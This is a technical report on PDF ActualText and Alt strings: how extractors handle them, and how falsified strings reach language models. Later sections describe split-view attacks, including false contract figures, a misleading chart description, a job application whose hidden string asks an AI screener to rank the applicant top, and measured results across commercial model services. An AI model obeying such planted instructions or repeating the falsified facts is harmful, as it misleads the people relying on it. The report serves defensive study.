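Adrian Johnson's patch, *Add support for ActualText attached to span tags* (2007), made Poppler's text extraction use ActualText. Albert Astals Cid added it to Poppler the same day, 9 December, with a fix for a memory leak (*2 commits*, 2007). The patch reads ActualText strings on marked-content sequences in the content stream, but not those in the structure tree.

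The patch changes what Poppler does when a sequence begins, when the page draws a character, and when a sequence ends. In simplified form:

```
when a sequence begins:
    if depth > 0:                       # already inside a replacement
        depth = depth + 1
    else if its properties contain ActualText:
        replacement = the ActualText string
        area = empty
        depth = 1

when the page draws a character:
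    if depth = 0:
        record the character and its position
    else:
        enlarge area to cover the glyph # but don't record the character

when a sequence ends:
    if depth > 0:
        depth = depth - 1
        if depth = 0:
            record replacement as if it filled area
```

In the earlier "office" example, Poppler records the "o" as usual. The BDC operator then opens a sequence with the ActualText "ffi". When Poppler reaches the joined glyph, it measures the glyph but records no character. At EMC, Poppler records "ffi" as though it were a single character with the joined glyph's size and position, then records "ce" as usual. The three pieces sit side by side, so pdftotext can join them into "office".

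pdftotext replaces the decoded text with the ActualText string before arranging the text into lines, so the output doesn't show that "ffi" came from ActualText. To compare the two versions, a program would have to extract the page again, ignoring ActualText.

The code also handles some cases that the PDF standard leaves open. If one ActualText sequence lies inside another, Poppler uses the outer string because it counts the inner sequence without reading its properties. An empty string removes the content from the output, and cairo writes empty strings for this purpose. The patch doesn't check the sequence's tag, so it also applies ActualText on tags other than Span. If a sequence has a string but draws no glyphs, the 2007 code places the string at the current drawing position with zero width and height.

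The patch could produce wrong output in two cases. The depth counter increases only for sequences that begin with BDC, the operator that carries properties, but decreases at every EMC. If a plain BMC sequence is inside an ActualText sequence, its EMC ends the replacement too early, and Poppler records the remaining glyphs as ordinary text after the string. The code also mismeasures the area when a page draws glyphs from right to left, as can happen in Arabic. It moves the left edge of the area to the new glyph but keeps the old width, so the area no longer covers the glyphs on the right.

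Treating the whole string as one character also prevented users from selecting text inside an ActualText sequence. Johnson (2012), in *TextOutput*, solved this by keeping every glyph and spreading the string's characters evenly across the glyphs. If the string has *n* characters and the sequence has *g* glyphs, glyph *i* gets the characters from position ⌊(*i* − 1)*n*/*g*⌋ + 1 to position ⌊*in*/*g*⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

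Liu and Ming's page shows "SAFE" but has the ActualText "FRAUD", so *n* is 5 and *g* is 4. The extractor assigns "F" to the S, "R" to the A, "A" to the F, and "UD" to the E. Selecting the whole word therefore copies "FRAUD", while selecting only the E copies "UD".

The even split is only a guess about which letters belong to which glyph. In LibreOffice's "The" example, the joined "Th" glyph would get only "T", and the "e" would get "he". The whole word is still correct, so the error matters only to someone who selects part of it.

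By 2012, Poppler no longer output an ActualText string for a sequence without glyphs. According to a comment in the patch, Acrobat Reader behaves the same way. A decorated initial drawn as a picture contains no glyph, so its ActualText never appears, even when it is accurate.

Under this rule, a string needs at least one glyph to attach to. The code never compares the length of the string with the number of glyphs, so a single printed letter could be replaced by a whole paragraph in the extracted text.

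### Strings in the wrong place, and strings that repeat

Because pdftotext arranges text by position, a replacement string with the wrong coordinates can land in the wrong part of a sentence. Hosny, in *Mis-placed ActualText strings*, reported an example to Poppler's developers. The page reads "This ⁂ is an asterism.", an asterism being an ornament made of three asterisks. pdftotext returned:

```
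This
is an asterism.
⁂
```

Every character is correct, but the ornament has moved to its own line after the sentence. Hosny's report doesn't give a cause, but a wrongly measured area would have this effect because pdftotext would then treat the ornament as part of a different line. Moving an ornament does little harm, but the same fault could change a sentence's meaning if the string were the word "not".

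Another fault is repeated characters. The forum post *Tagged PDF with ActualText* includes the drawing instructions for its Arabic text, which consists of six sequences, each with its own ActualText string. The sequences draw 3, 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1 glyphs. In the text copied from the tagged file, each sequence's letter appears as many times as the sequence has glyphs.

The software therefore seems to have inserted the whole string once for every glyph, rather than once at the end of the sequence as Poppler does. This happened only when the file had a structure tree, so the software apparently handled tagged and untagged files differently, even though the strings were in the same place in both.

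Using ActualText can also make the extracted text worse even when the string is in the right place and appears only once. In the MuPDF forum's *Spaces missing after extracting text with Page.get_text()*, a user of PyMuPDF, the Python version of the MuPDF library, found that words in a research paper ran together. The page shows "with HBM-like bandwidth", but the extracted text appeared to read "withHBM-like bandwidth".

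The paper's ActualText contained two zero-width spaces where the page shows an ordinary gap. A zero-width space takes up no room and marks where a line may break, so software that splits text at ordinary spaces would treat the two words as one. A respondent on the MuPDF forum suggested telling PyMuPDF to ignore ActualText, and the user confirmed that this restored the spaces. Nobody in the thread knew why the file contained these strings, and two zero-width spaces in a row serve no purpose.

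### The check that PDFium removed

PDFium, the PDF library in Chrome, used to ignore an ActualText string if the font in use at that point on the page had none of the string's characters. It output the decoded text instead. This check had been in the code since PDFium's first release.

In 2025, the PDFium developers removed it. They wrote that they couldn't tell why anyone would have wanted it, and considered phishing as one possible reason. An attacker might want a page to show one text but give a different one to anyone who copies it or listens to it through a screen reader. The developers specifically mentioned confusables, characters that look alike but have different Unicode numbers, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". A web address with one letter swapped this way looks the same but leads somewhere else.

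The developers argued against keeping the check for this purpose because attackers could easily get around it. A PDF can include its own fonts, and whoever makes the file can add mappings for any characters they need. The developers also argued that the check broke legitimate files by discarding the strings that preserve characters missing from the font.

The first argument is, if anything, understated. The check tested whether the font contained any of the string's characters and never compared the string with the page. A font that can draw "SAFE" must contain an A and an F, which are also in "FRAUD", so the false string "FRAUD" would have passed without any changes to the font. An address with one Cyrillic letter among Latin ones would have passed too. The check could stop only strings written entirely in characters that the font lacked, and honest strings were at least as likely as false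 ones to be written that way.

The test added with the change uses ActualText to replace English words with Chinese ones. The old code failed it because the test font didn't contain both sets of characters. PDFium now outputs the ActualText string even if it shares no characters with the visible words. This is correct for a file that needs it, but PDFium leaves any comparison with the page to other software.

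### "P1%" on the page, "82.35%" in the text

A PyMuPDF user noticed that text extraction returned a different percentage from the one on the page. On 4 September 2024, a developer with the username Jorj reported the mismatch as a critical bug in the Ghostscript bug tracker, which MuPDF shares. MuPDF's developers then had to decide what to do about it.

In the OSHA document from the earlier example, MuPDF extracted "82.35%" where all viewers, including its own, displayed "P1%". Other extractors also returned "P1%".

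The extracted text also split "with" across two lines, as "wi" and "th". The replacement is three characters longer than the visible text, so the break may have fallen where the first line's glyphs ended. Poppler's even split could also produce this kind of error.

On 9 September, the developer Sebastian Rasmussen found the ActualText string in the structure tree. It covered the whole sentence containing the percentage and the sentence after it. An extractor that reads ActualText only from marked-content sequences, as Poppler's 2007 patch does, would not have used this string.

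Rasmussen concluded that MuPDF was doing nothing wrong, because the PDF specification calls for software to take ActualText into account when it extracts text for searching or indexing. But Rasmussen also suggested an option to ignore the strings. Jorj agreed that an option would make sense but said its main weakness was that programmers don't know in advance which files need it. Jorj added that not delivering ActualText had also been a problem, which the developers had only recently fixed.

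Rasmussen wrote the option within a day. It makes MuPDF keep the original text and is off by default. Rasmussen still considered honouring ActualText a good default "since the PDF spec proposes exactly that". The bug report was closed as fixed on 21 November 2024. Nobody in the discussion established how the document came to contain two different values.

Rasmussen's reading of the specification is sound, and a library that ignored ActualText by default would lose the corrections that Chrome, LibreOffice and other programs write. Jorj's objection is about the results of following the specification. A programmer who receives "82.35%" sees a plausible number in a grammatical sentence and has no reason to try the option. The option also applies to every string at once, so turning it on would restore "P1%" but drop every correct ActualText string in the document.

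### Which tools honour the string

In *Semantic Integrity Failures in Document-to-LLM Supply Chains*, an earlier version of their paper on split-view PDFs, Liu and Ming (2026) tested 16 tools with 25 one-page PDFs they had made. Each PDF used a different technique to make the extracted text differ from the visible page, and each contained a canary, a harmless marker unique to that file. If the canary appeared in a tool's output, the technique had worked.

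Two of the files used ActualText on marked-content sequences. One replaced a whole stretch of text with a single string, and the other gave individual characters their own strings. The second file was included because some extractors might handle a long replacement properly but still produce stray spaces or a partial result when each string covers one character.

Ten of the tools can both display a page and extract its text. For these, Liu and Ming compared the extracted text with the tool's own picture of the page, first using OCR and then checking every picture by eye. A tool failed only if its page looked normal and its text contained the canary or another expected wrong output. The other six tools produce text for other software to use, so Liu and Ming checked that text for the same wrong outputs.

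Five of the ten tools that display pages honoured ActualText in both files: MuPDF, Poppler, Xpdf, PDFium and PDFBox. PDF.js, Ghostscript, Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert did not. None of the six text tools honoured it either. These were the Python libraries pypdf and pdfminer.six, and four products that prepare documents for language models (LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured).

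The six text tools were not safer in general. When Liu and Ming falsified a font's ToUnicode map instead, all six output the false text, as did seven of the ten tools that display pages. pypdf ignored ActualText but was exposed to 20 of the 25 techniques, more than MuPDF or Poppler. These tools most likely pass the ActualText test because they don't implement the feature, rather than because they compare the string with the page, so they would also ignore an accurate correction.

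Acrobat's result seems to contradict Kew's 2016 test with Hindi text. This may be because Acrobat uses ActualText for copying and searching but not for exporting text. Wagner had trouble with the "save as text" command, and Liu and Ming describe Acrobat's failures on some of their other files as happening during text export. If this explanation is right, a person copying text and an automated process exporting it could get different text from the same program.

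Another result in the paper seems to conflict with the count of zero for the text tools. Liu and Ming transferred 14 of the techniques, including both uses of ActualText, into an existing PDF to check that they work outside specially made files. They report that at least one of the six text tools recovered each marker. If so, at least one tool output an ActualText string in this second test after ignoring both in the first. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the zero is good evidence about the small test files but weaker evidence about PDFs in general.

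The ActualText files also stored the string only on marked-content sequences, though a PDF can store it on structure elements too. The MuPDF bug involved a string in the structure tree, and the other extractors that people tried on that file returned the visible text. A tool that uses ActualText on a sequence may ignore it on a structure element, and the test results don't show which tools do.

Users often can't see which extractor an application uses. Liu and Ming examined the text that Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running language models on a personal computer, passed to the model. Neither program passed on the ActualText strings, because their bundled extractors ignore them. This protection could disappear if the developers switched extractors.

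LangChain, a common framework for building applications on language models, makes such a switch easy. It offers separate loaders for pypdf, pdfminer.six, PyMuPDF and PDFium, among others. Liu and Ming point out that the security of a LangChain application depends on the loader, not the framework. In their tests, the libraries behind the first two loaders ignored ActualText and those behind the other two used it. A developer who changes loaders to get faster extraction or better tables may therefore also change whether the model receives the substitute strings.

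### Current defaults

By default, PyMuPDF extracts ActualText in place of the page's text. Its *Constants and Enumerations* page lists a flag, `TEXT_IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT`, that turns this off, but none of the nine default flag combinations includes it. One of those combinations is for searching, so a search also looks through the replacement strings unless the programmer changes the setting.

The flag is easy to misuse. The call suggested on the MuPDF forum was `page.get_text(flags=pymupdf.TEXT_IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT)`. A value for `flags` replaces the default combination instead of adding to it, so this call also turns off the setting that leaves out characters lying entirely outside the page. The programmer would stop reading ActualText but could start reading text that someone had hidden beyond the page's edge. Combining the flag with the defaults avoids this:

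```
flags = pymupdf.TEXTFLAGS_TEXT | pymupdf.TEXT_IGNORE_ACTUALTEXT
text = page.get_text(flags=flags)
```

PyMuPDF's documentation describes the flag as ignoring the stored text "in favor of the displayed text". The library actually decodes the glyphs, so a false ToUnicode map can still make the extracted text differ from what the page displays. MuPDF was one of the seven tools that output the false text in Liu and Ming's test of the map.

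pypdf takes a different view of the format. pypdf's *Extract Text from a PDF* tells users that PDF files "don't contain a semantic layer". This is true of many files but not of tagged ones. The statement fits the test result, since a library that doesn't expect semantic information in a PDF has little reason to look for ActualText.

The evidence for PDFBox, PDF.js and pdfminer.six comes only from Liu and Ming's tests, which did not include iText, another widely used PDF library. Their test files are public, so a developer can run the two ActualText files through any library to see which text it extracts. The test is worth repeating after an upgrade, because new defaults and bug fixes can change the result. PyMuPDF's *Change Log* lists four releases between February and April 2026, followed by version 1.28.0.

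The table shows how each tool treated ActualText on marked-content sequences, as of July 2026.

| Tool | Default behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | Honours it, with an option to ignore it | Ghostscript bug report, 2024; Liu and Ming, 2026 |
| PyMuPDF | Honours it, with a flag to ignore it | PyMuPDF documentation, July 2026 |
| Poppler | Honours it | Johnson, 2007; Liu and Ming, 2026 |
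| PDFium | Honours it, with no font check since 2025 | PDFium, 2025; Liu and Ming, 2026 |
| PDFBox, Xpdf | Honour it | Liu and Ming, 2026 |
| Adobe Acrobat | Ignores it in text export; used it for copying and searching in 2016 | Liu and Ming, 2026; Kew, 2016 |
| PDF.js, Ghostscript, Foxit, PDF Expert | Ignore it | Liu and Ming, 2026 |
| pypdf, pdfminer.six | Ignore it | Liu and Ming, 2026 |
| LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling, Unstructured | Ignore it | Liu and Ming, 2026 |
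| iText | Not tested | None |

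## How alternate text reaches a model

Programs that extract plain text usually skip Alt, even when they use ActualText. An ActualText string stands for characters, so it fits into a line of text, but a description of a photograph has no obvious place there. Alt is also harder to find because it normally belongs to an element of the structure tree, which is separate from the drawing instructions that an extractor reads. In *Alternate text for images in output xml / html*, a request to Poppler's developers, a user asked for image descriptions in the program's XML output and noted that getting them would mean going through the structure tree.

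### Matching a description to its content

Software that reads the tree starts at the root and works through each element and its children in order. In simplified form:

```
visit(element):
    content = empty list
    for each child of element, in order:
        if child is another element:
            add visit(child) to content
        else:                          # child is a marked-content number
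            add page_content[child.stream, child.number] to content
    return element's type, Alt and content
```

In the earlier heron example, the software uses the number 4 to connect the Figure element and its description to the photograph. This procedure doesn't require the element to have any content, so a program that follows it could output a description that isn't attached to any mark on the page.

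The software also has to recognise the element as a figure. W3C notes that the tag may have another name, such as one in the author's language, if the file's role map links that name to the standard one.

Marked-content numbers are unique only within one content stream. A page can include self-contained drawings, called form XObjects, that have their own streams. Two on the same page can both use the number 0, so the extraction library pdf_oxide looks up content by stream and number, as its source code on Docs.rs shows. Software that uses only the page and number could attach a description to the wrong drawing. Charts are often form XObjects, so this error could affect the content that most needs descriptions.

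Another difficulty is that the tree and the page layout divide the text differently. pkg.go.dev's *doc* (2026), the documentation of a small PDF converter written in Go, reports that the converter's layout analysis put 12 percent of the headings in the Well-Tagged PDF specification in the same block as the text that followed. Matching whole blocks to elements would have added that text to the headings, so the converter matches shorter runs of text. It also reports that all of clause 1 in the PDF 2.0 standard lies outside any marked-content sequence, so no element refers to it. A program that outputs only what the tree refers to would omit the clause.

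A PDF can also include a flag that marks its tags as suspect. pdf_oxide treats the structure as reliable if the file is marked as tagged and this flag isn't set. This check helps with files from careful software, but whoever writes a false description also controls both settings.

### Structure-tree interfaces in libraries

PDFium has separate functions for reading an element's Alt and its ActualText. PDF.js, the library behind Firefox's PDF viewer, returns a page's text from `getTextContent()` and its structure tree from `getStructTree()`. Alt is a property of the elements in that tree. pdfplumber, a Python library built on pdfminer.six, provides the tree as `structure_tree`, with separate fields for Alt and ActualText.

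Ordinary text extraction with these three libraries leaves out Alt. A developer has to request the structure tree and copy the descriptions into the model's input. The libraries label each description and keep it beside the content, but the developer's code has to preserve that label. If the code joins every string in the tree into one block of text, the result no longer distinguishes descriptions from the words on the page.

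pdf_oxide has separate fields for Alt, ActualText and E. It also has an index for inserting ActualText into extracted text, and the same part of the code has no such index for Alt or E. This suggests that its plain text leaves both out, though a program can still read the fields.

Other tools print the structure tree for inspection or further processing. The `tree` command in pdftl's *dump tags* lists each element's page, marked-content number, Alt and ActualText, so a developer can see which strings a file contains before choosing a converter. Glyph & Cog, which develops Xpdf, documents an XML format in *Structure Tree*. If the user enables structure-tree output, each element can have an `alt` attribute, which labels the description without replacing the page content, and the marked-content numbers beneath the element link to that content.

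### From tagged PDF to HTML

The PDF Association's *Deriving HTML from PDF* (2019) describes an algorithm for turning a tagged PDF into a web page. Its introduction mentions search engines, machine learning and artificial intelligence as uses that need a document's information more than its appearance. The algorithm treats the three substitute strings as follows.

| In the PDF | In the HTML |
|---|---|
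| Alt on a Figure or Formula element | The `alt` attribute of an image |
| ActualText on an element | The element's text, in place of everything beneath it |
| E on an element | The `title` attribute of an `abbr` element around the abbreviation |
| Alt on a marked-content sequence | An `alt` attribute on a `span` around the content |

Alt therefore appears by default, has a label, and accompanies the image. ActualText loses its label because HTML has no equivalent concept, as the PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* explains. The algorithm puts the string in a `span` element that looks the same as a `span` around ordinary text.

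The algorithm makes an exception for figures placed directly inside a paragraph, a heading or certain other inline elements. It drops the Figure element and continues with its contents, and the document's example produces an image with no `alt` attribute. Moving a standalone picture into a paragraph can therefore remove its description from the HTML.

E is less likely than Alt to reach a model through HTML. For "Dr. Jones", the algorithm puts the expansion in an attribute, producing `<abbr title="Doctor">Dr.</abbr> Jones`. Software that converts the HTML to plain text will usually keep "Dr." and discard the attribute. The `alt` attribute on a `span` will probably disappear too, because HTML defines `alt` only for images and a few other elements. A Markdown converter can keep an image's `alt` text, because Markdown's image syntax, `![description](file)`, includes a description.

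The document's security annex deals with malicious code, such as JavaScript hidden in an uploaded PDF. The measures it recommends would not catch a false description, which contains no code.

These rules come from version 1.0. The PDF Association's *Tagged PDF-related projects* lists version 1.2, published in September 2026. The PDF Association (2026) calls the update substantially expanded, so newer software may handle some cases differently. Dual Lab (2026) has also revised how ngPDF, a web application that demonstrates the algorithm, processes Alt, E and ActualText.

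IDRsolutions' *Extract Content as JSON, HTML, XML and more* gives an example of the HTML route. It includes the HTML that JPedal, a Java library, produced from the Well-Tagged PDF specification. In that HTML, the logo from the first page is an image whose `alt` attribute contains "PDF Association Logo".

### Converters that write Markdown

Version 0.2.0 of the Go converter instead gives each block of content a single `Alt` field, which holds either the PDF's Alt string or its ActualText. According to the documentation, output code uses this field in preference to the text decoded from the glyphs, so a description can replace the words inside a figure. The field doesn't record whether its text came from Alt or ActualText. The converter marks pages whose text came from OCR so that a model won't take inferred text as fact, but it has no similar mark for text from Alt. According to pkg.go.dev,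 no other published package imports the converter, so its design isn't evidence of common practice.

Cloudflare offers a more widely available route. *Markdown conversion in Workers AI* (2025) introduced its conversion method for developers of AI applications and agents. According to Cloudflare's *How it works*, the converter checks every PDF for a structure tree. If it finds one, it builds the Markdown from the tree. Otherwise, it returns the page's text as it is. Whoever makes the file therefore determines which method the converter uses, and the developer doesn't have to turn anything on. Alt is part of the tree, so the Markdown may well include it, but Cloudflare doesn't mention alternate text in its description of the process.

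OpenDataLoader needs the option `use_struct_tree=True` to use a PDF's structure, as both its own instructions and LangChain's guide to it show. Figure descriptions may then appear in the output, but the option's existence doesn't establish that they do. Image settings may also matter, because OpenDataLoader saves images as separate files by default, while LangChain's loader leaves them out. A description attached to an image might therefore be kept in one setup and lost in the other.

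### The accessibility tree in a browser

A browser builds an accessibility tree for screen readers, which lists the headings, links, images and other items on a page with their names. If a browser also builds this tree for an open PDF, an AI agent that reads the tree instead of a screenshot could receive an image's Alt text as its name.

A commenter wrote in August 2020, in a discussion copied in Lightrun's *Include support for tagged PDFs*, that Edge and Chrome supported tagged PDFs but Firefox didn't pass on the tags. A developer working on PDF.js described an early attempt that looked up the structure element for each marked-content sequence and gave the text on the page a matching role. This worked for headings and for images with Alt, but not for nested structures such as lists and tables. The developer proposed walking the structure tree instead and linking each element to the text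 and form fields already on the page. PDF.js now builds a separate layer from the tree and puts the Alt string in an `aria-label` attribute, which browsers use as an item's name.

No finished standard yet defines how browsers should present a PDF's tags. Rayius, Kinsey and Craig have started one at W3C, *PDF Accessibility API Mappings 1.0*, but most sections of the draft are placeholders. Its security section is a single sentence stating that the specification introduces no new concerns. The PDF Association lists how to treat an element with both Alt and ActualText as an open question.

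For figures that contain text, a participant in W3C's *PDF-AAM Teleconference* (2025) suggested placing an image inside the figure and giving the image the Alt string, but noted that the text inside the figure would then go unread. With a chart, a listener, or an agent using the same tree, would get the description without the labels.

### What is documented and what is tested

The evidence for most of these routes comes from documentation. JPedal's sample is real output, but it comes from the vendor and covers one truthful description. OneOffTech ran a test file through a range of PDF parsers, but the file covered seven ways of hiding or disguising text on the page, not alternate text.

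| Route | Alt in the output by default? | Labelled as a description? | Beside the content or in its place? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFium, PDF.js, pdfplumber | No, the program must request the tree | Yes | Beside | Documented |
| pdf_oxide | Probably not in plain text | Yes, in its own field | Beside | Documented field; default inferred from the code |
| Glyph & Cog's XML | No, the user must enable it | Yes | Beside | Documented |
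| PDF Association's HTML algorithm, version 1.0 | Yes, except for some inline figures | Yes | Beside the image | Documented |
| JPedal's structured HTML | Yes, in the published sample | Yes | Beside the image | Vendor's sample output |
| Go converter, version 0.2.0 | Yes | Shares a field with ActualText | In its place | Documented |
| Cloudflare | Unconfirmed, though it reads the tree by default | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Tree documented; Alt plausible |
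| OpenDataLoader | No, the tree needs an option | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Option documented; Alt plausible |
| Browser accessibility tree | Yes in PDF.js; varies by browser | Yes, as an item's name | Beside, but text inside the figure may go unread | Browser support documented; use by AI agents plausible |

### A chart with a false description

Suppose a company report contains a bar chart of sales. The chart shows 40 million euros for 2024 and 42 million for 2025, a rise of 5 percent, with the years and values drawn as ordinary text. The Alt string gives a different rise:

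```
/Figure << /MCID 7 >> BDC      % begin the chart
...                            % draw the bars, years and values
EMC                            % end the chart

<< /Type /StructElem /S /Figure /P 11 0 R /Pg 3 0 R /K 7
   /Alt (Bar chart: sales rose 18 percent from 2024 to 2025) >>
```

An extractor that ignores the structure tree outputs the years and the two values but not the 18 percent. The results for the two converters below follow from their documented rules, not from a test run.

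Under the PDF Association's algorithm, software that needs to preserve a chart's appearance converts all its parts together, either into a bitmap image or into SVG, a format for line drawings. If it chooses a bitmap, the HTML is:

```
<figure>
  <img src="chart.png"
       alt="Bar chart: sales rose 18 percent from 2024 to 2025"/>
</figure>
```

A typical Markdown converter would turn this into:

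```
![Bar chart: sales rose 18 percent from 2024 to 2025](chart.png)
```

The Markdown still identifies the string as an image description, but the values 40 and 42 now appear only as pixels in `chart.png`. If the application sends the model only the text, the model receives the false percentage with nothing to check it against. If the application also sends the picture, a model that can interpret images may notice the conflict.

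The Go converter reads the same Figure element and finds both the text drawn inside the chart and the Alt string. Its output code gives the `Alt` field priority, so the description replaces "2024", "40", "2025" and "42". The result contains the same false claim and lacks the same values, this time without an intermediate image. A model asked how much sales grew would probably answer 18 percent in both cases.

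Both extractions include the false percentage and omit the missing values, so they are unsound and incomplete in Liu and Ming's terms. An author who updates a chart but forgets to update its description would produce the same file, so this needn't involve an attacker.

To tell the false description from the truthful one, "sales rose 5 percent", a checker has to read the values from the chart and calculate the change. Searching the page for the number in the description wouldn't identify the error reliably, because the chart doesn't print the 5 either.

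## What has been measured when a substitute string is falsified

A false substitute string can change a fact, add a claim, remove visible words or carry an instruction to a language model. Liu and Ming measured how commercial services respond to false ActualText that changes or adds facts.

### Four effects of a false string

Suppose a contract's page shows the sentence "Payment is due within 30 days." and the number has the ActualText "90":

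```
(Payment is due within ) Tj          % ordinary text
/Span << /ActualText (90) >> BDC     % the replacement string
(30) Tj                              % the number on the page
EMC
( days.) Tj                          % ordinary text
```

Anyone who opens or prints the file sees a 30-day payment term, but an extractor that uses ActualText outputs "Payment is due within 90 days." The sentence is grammatical and 90 days is a common payment term, so nothing in the extracted text looks wrong. A bookkeeper who asks a language model when to pay could pay two months late.

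Small changes to the contract produce the other effects:

| Effect | Sentence on the page | Words under the string | ActualText | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a fact | Payment is due within 30 days. | 30 | 90 | Payment is due within 90 days. |
| Adds a claim | Payment is due within 30 days. | 30 days | 30 days, or 90 days on request | Payment is due within 30 days, or 90 days on request. |
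| Removes words | Payment is due within 30 days, not 90 days. | 30 days, not | Empty | Payment is due within 90 days. |
| Carries an instruction | Payment is due within 30 days. | The whole sentence | A request that the AI system report 90 days | The request, in place of the sentence |

In Liu and Ming's terms, changing the number makes the extraction unsound and incomplete, because the extracted text contradicts the page and omits the real term. The added exception makes it unsound but leaves the 30 days in place. Someone who checks the model's answer against the page will find the 30 days and may not look for the exception.

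The removal example contains no false words, so a filter that checks the strings for suspicious content has nothing to find. The removal works only if the extractor treats an empty string as a deletion, as Poppler's 2007 code does. An author can avoid depending on this by attaching a string to a whole paragraph and copying in everything except one sentence, such as the one about late fees.

If the extracted text of a contract gives 90 days where the visible page gives a different figure, a model that reports the text accurately gives the wrong answer. A command in the text works only if the model obeys it, and developers can train models not to obey commands in documents. That training doesn't help with the false figure, which looks like any other fact in the contract.

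The cases in the first three rows of the table can arise without an attacker, as with the outdated chart description. An author might change the term on the page from 90 days to 30 and leave the old string in place.

### Wermelinger's job application

In *Invisible Ink*, a September 2025 talk for the PDF Association, software engineer Felix Wermelinger of Pdf Tools showed how an applicant could use ActualText to influence an employer's screening software. In the scenario, the employer extracts the text of each application and passes it to an AI system, which decides whether the applicant advances.

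One slide shows the drawing instructions for a line about the applicant's record in software design and system architecture. The line's ActualText instead contains a request to make the applicant the top choice and give them the best score. A recruiter would see an ordinary sentence, while an extractor that uses ActualText would pass the request to the screening system.

Wermelinger also pointed out that such a blunt command is easy to detect. An applicant could gain an advantage without one by padding their experience or improving their job titles. This is like replacing 30 days with 90 rather than telling a model to report 90.

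Another example in the talk concerns redaction, the removal of confidential information before publication. The page shows only a first name and a telephone number, but the ActualText also contains the person's surname and job title. If the redaction software removes the visible words but keeps the ActualText, a language model could repeat details that the publisher meant to delete. Here the added information is true, and the harm comes from disclosing it.

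The slides don't report a test on any model, so they show that the technique is possible but not how often it works. Liu and Ming posted the first version of their paper in June 2026, nine months after the talk. They compared their 25 mechanisms with seven earlier works (research papers and an open-source toolkit), which did not include Wermelinger's talk, and found no counterpart for either of their ActualText cases. Liu and Ming's main addition was to measure what happens when such a file reaches a commercial service.

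### How Liu and Ming tested the services

For the main test, Liu and Ming chose seven vendors that accept PDFs through an official API. They used the most capable suitable model available from each vendor in March 2026. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Alibaba's Qwen-Long and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

Each test document was a single page using one of the 25 mechanisms. Before sending the documents to the services, Liu and Ming displayed every page in ten PDF tools and checked by eye that none of them showed the false claim or answer.

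For some documents, the model had to summarize a short article in two or three sentences for a daily news brief. In the ActualText version, the visible page shows a story about a public library reopening after a year of repairs, but the replacement string gives the extractor a different text. The attempt succeeded if the summary contained the false claim from that text. Liu and Ming searched the summaries for terms absent from the visible page, then read every apparent success. They did not count summaries that only warned about hidden text.

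For other documents, the model had to answer a question about a short piece of text, such as a code, using only the document and returning only the exact answer. In one document, which used a different mechanism, the page showed the code LARK-27 but the extractor returned LARK-27XQ9. The attempt succeeded if the model answered LARK-27XQ9.

The question test closely resembles the payment example. The model has to find one value in a short sentence, and the extractor gives it the wrong one. But the model may return only the exact answer, so it can't mention that the page shows something else. A wrong answer therefore doesn't establish that the model failed to notice the conflict.

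For ActualText, Liu and Ming reused the two cases from their extractor tests. They tested the single replacement string in both a summary and a question, and the character-by-character strings only in a question. They made ten calls for each of these three combinations on each of the seven services, a total of 210 calls for ActualText.

To check that the models were not inventing the false claims, Liu and Ming made control files with the same visible text but without the manipulation. They used the same prompts and made five calls per document on each service. The false claim or answer appeared in none of the 1,260 control calls, 105 of which used the controls for the ActualText documents.

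That result makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, 3/*n* is a standard estimate of the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence. For 1,260 trials, this is about 0.24 percent. Liu and Ming counted a mechanism as working on a service if even one call succeeded. Even at that highest rate, a set of ten calls would produce at least one accidental success only about 2.4 percent of the time:

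1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰ ≈ 0.024

The estimate is rough because repeated calls to one service about the same document are not fully independent. It also pools all the documents; the 105 ActualText controls alone are consistent with a rate of up to about 3 percent.

Few mechanisms worked only occasionally, so the one-success rule did little to exaggerate the danger. Of the 69 combinations of mechanism and service that worked at least once in the summary test, 65 worked in at least eight of the ten calls. For questions, 96 of 100 did. A service usually either let a given mechanism through nearly every time or blocked it nearly every time, as one would expect if the extractor decides the outcome.

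### Results for ActualText

ActualText worked on some routes and failed on others. The table also gives the number of mechanisms, out of 25, that worked on each route.

| Route | False ActualText | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, official API | Both cases worked | 21 |
| GPT-5.3, official API | Both cases worked | 21 |
| GPT-5.5, official API | Both cases worked | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure | Both cases worked, judging by the cases that failed | 17 |
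| Kimi K2.6, official API | Both cases worked | 17 |
| Gemini web chat, up to 80 pages | Neither case worked | 0 |
| Gemini web chat, 120 pages | Both cases worked | 21 |
| Ollama | Neither string reached the model | 16 |
| LM Studio | Neither string reached the model | 17 |

The total number of mechanisms that worked on a system is a poor guide to whether ActualText did. Seventeen worked on Kimi K2.6 and seventeen on LM Studio, but of the two, ActualText worked only on Kimi. A developer can find out whether a service would report 90 days only by testing that case.

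Liu and Ming group the two ActualText cases with the false ToUnicode map and call all three semantic overrides. All three worked on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. On Kimi, only 7 of the 11 ways of hiding text worked, so the service apparently filters some invisible text. That filtering didn't stop ActualText, which replaces visible words.

The totals for two of the other services imply that at least one of the three semantic overrides failed on each, though it could have been the ToUnicode map rather than ActualText. Twelve mechanisms worked on Gemini 3 through its API. Ten of them hid text and none involved font decoding, so the other two came from a group of six, made up of the three semantic overrides and three cases that change the reading order. Fourteen worked on GLM-5.1: all 11 that hid text, one that involved font decoding, and two from the same group of six.

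The totals for Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Qwen-Long were 15, 17 and 17, which are compatible with either result for ActualText. The same 15 mechanisms worked on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so the ActualText result was the same on all three. These models differ considerably in capability, which suggests that they share an extraction system that would give even the most capable of them the same wrong text.

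OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was no longer vulnerable to text placed off the page, set in a near-zero font size or squashed to zero height. Blocking these ways of making text invisible made no difference to semantic overrides. The same three mechanisms, along with one that changed the reading order, failed when Liu and Ming used GPT-5.4 through Azure. Those four failures account for the whole drop from 21 to 17, so the ActualText cases evidently still worked there.

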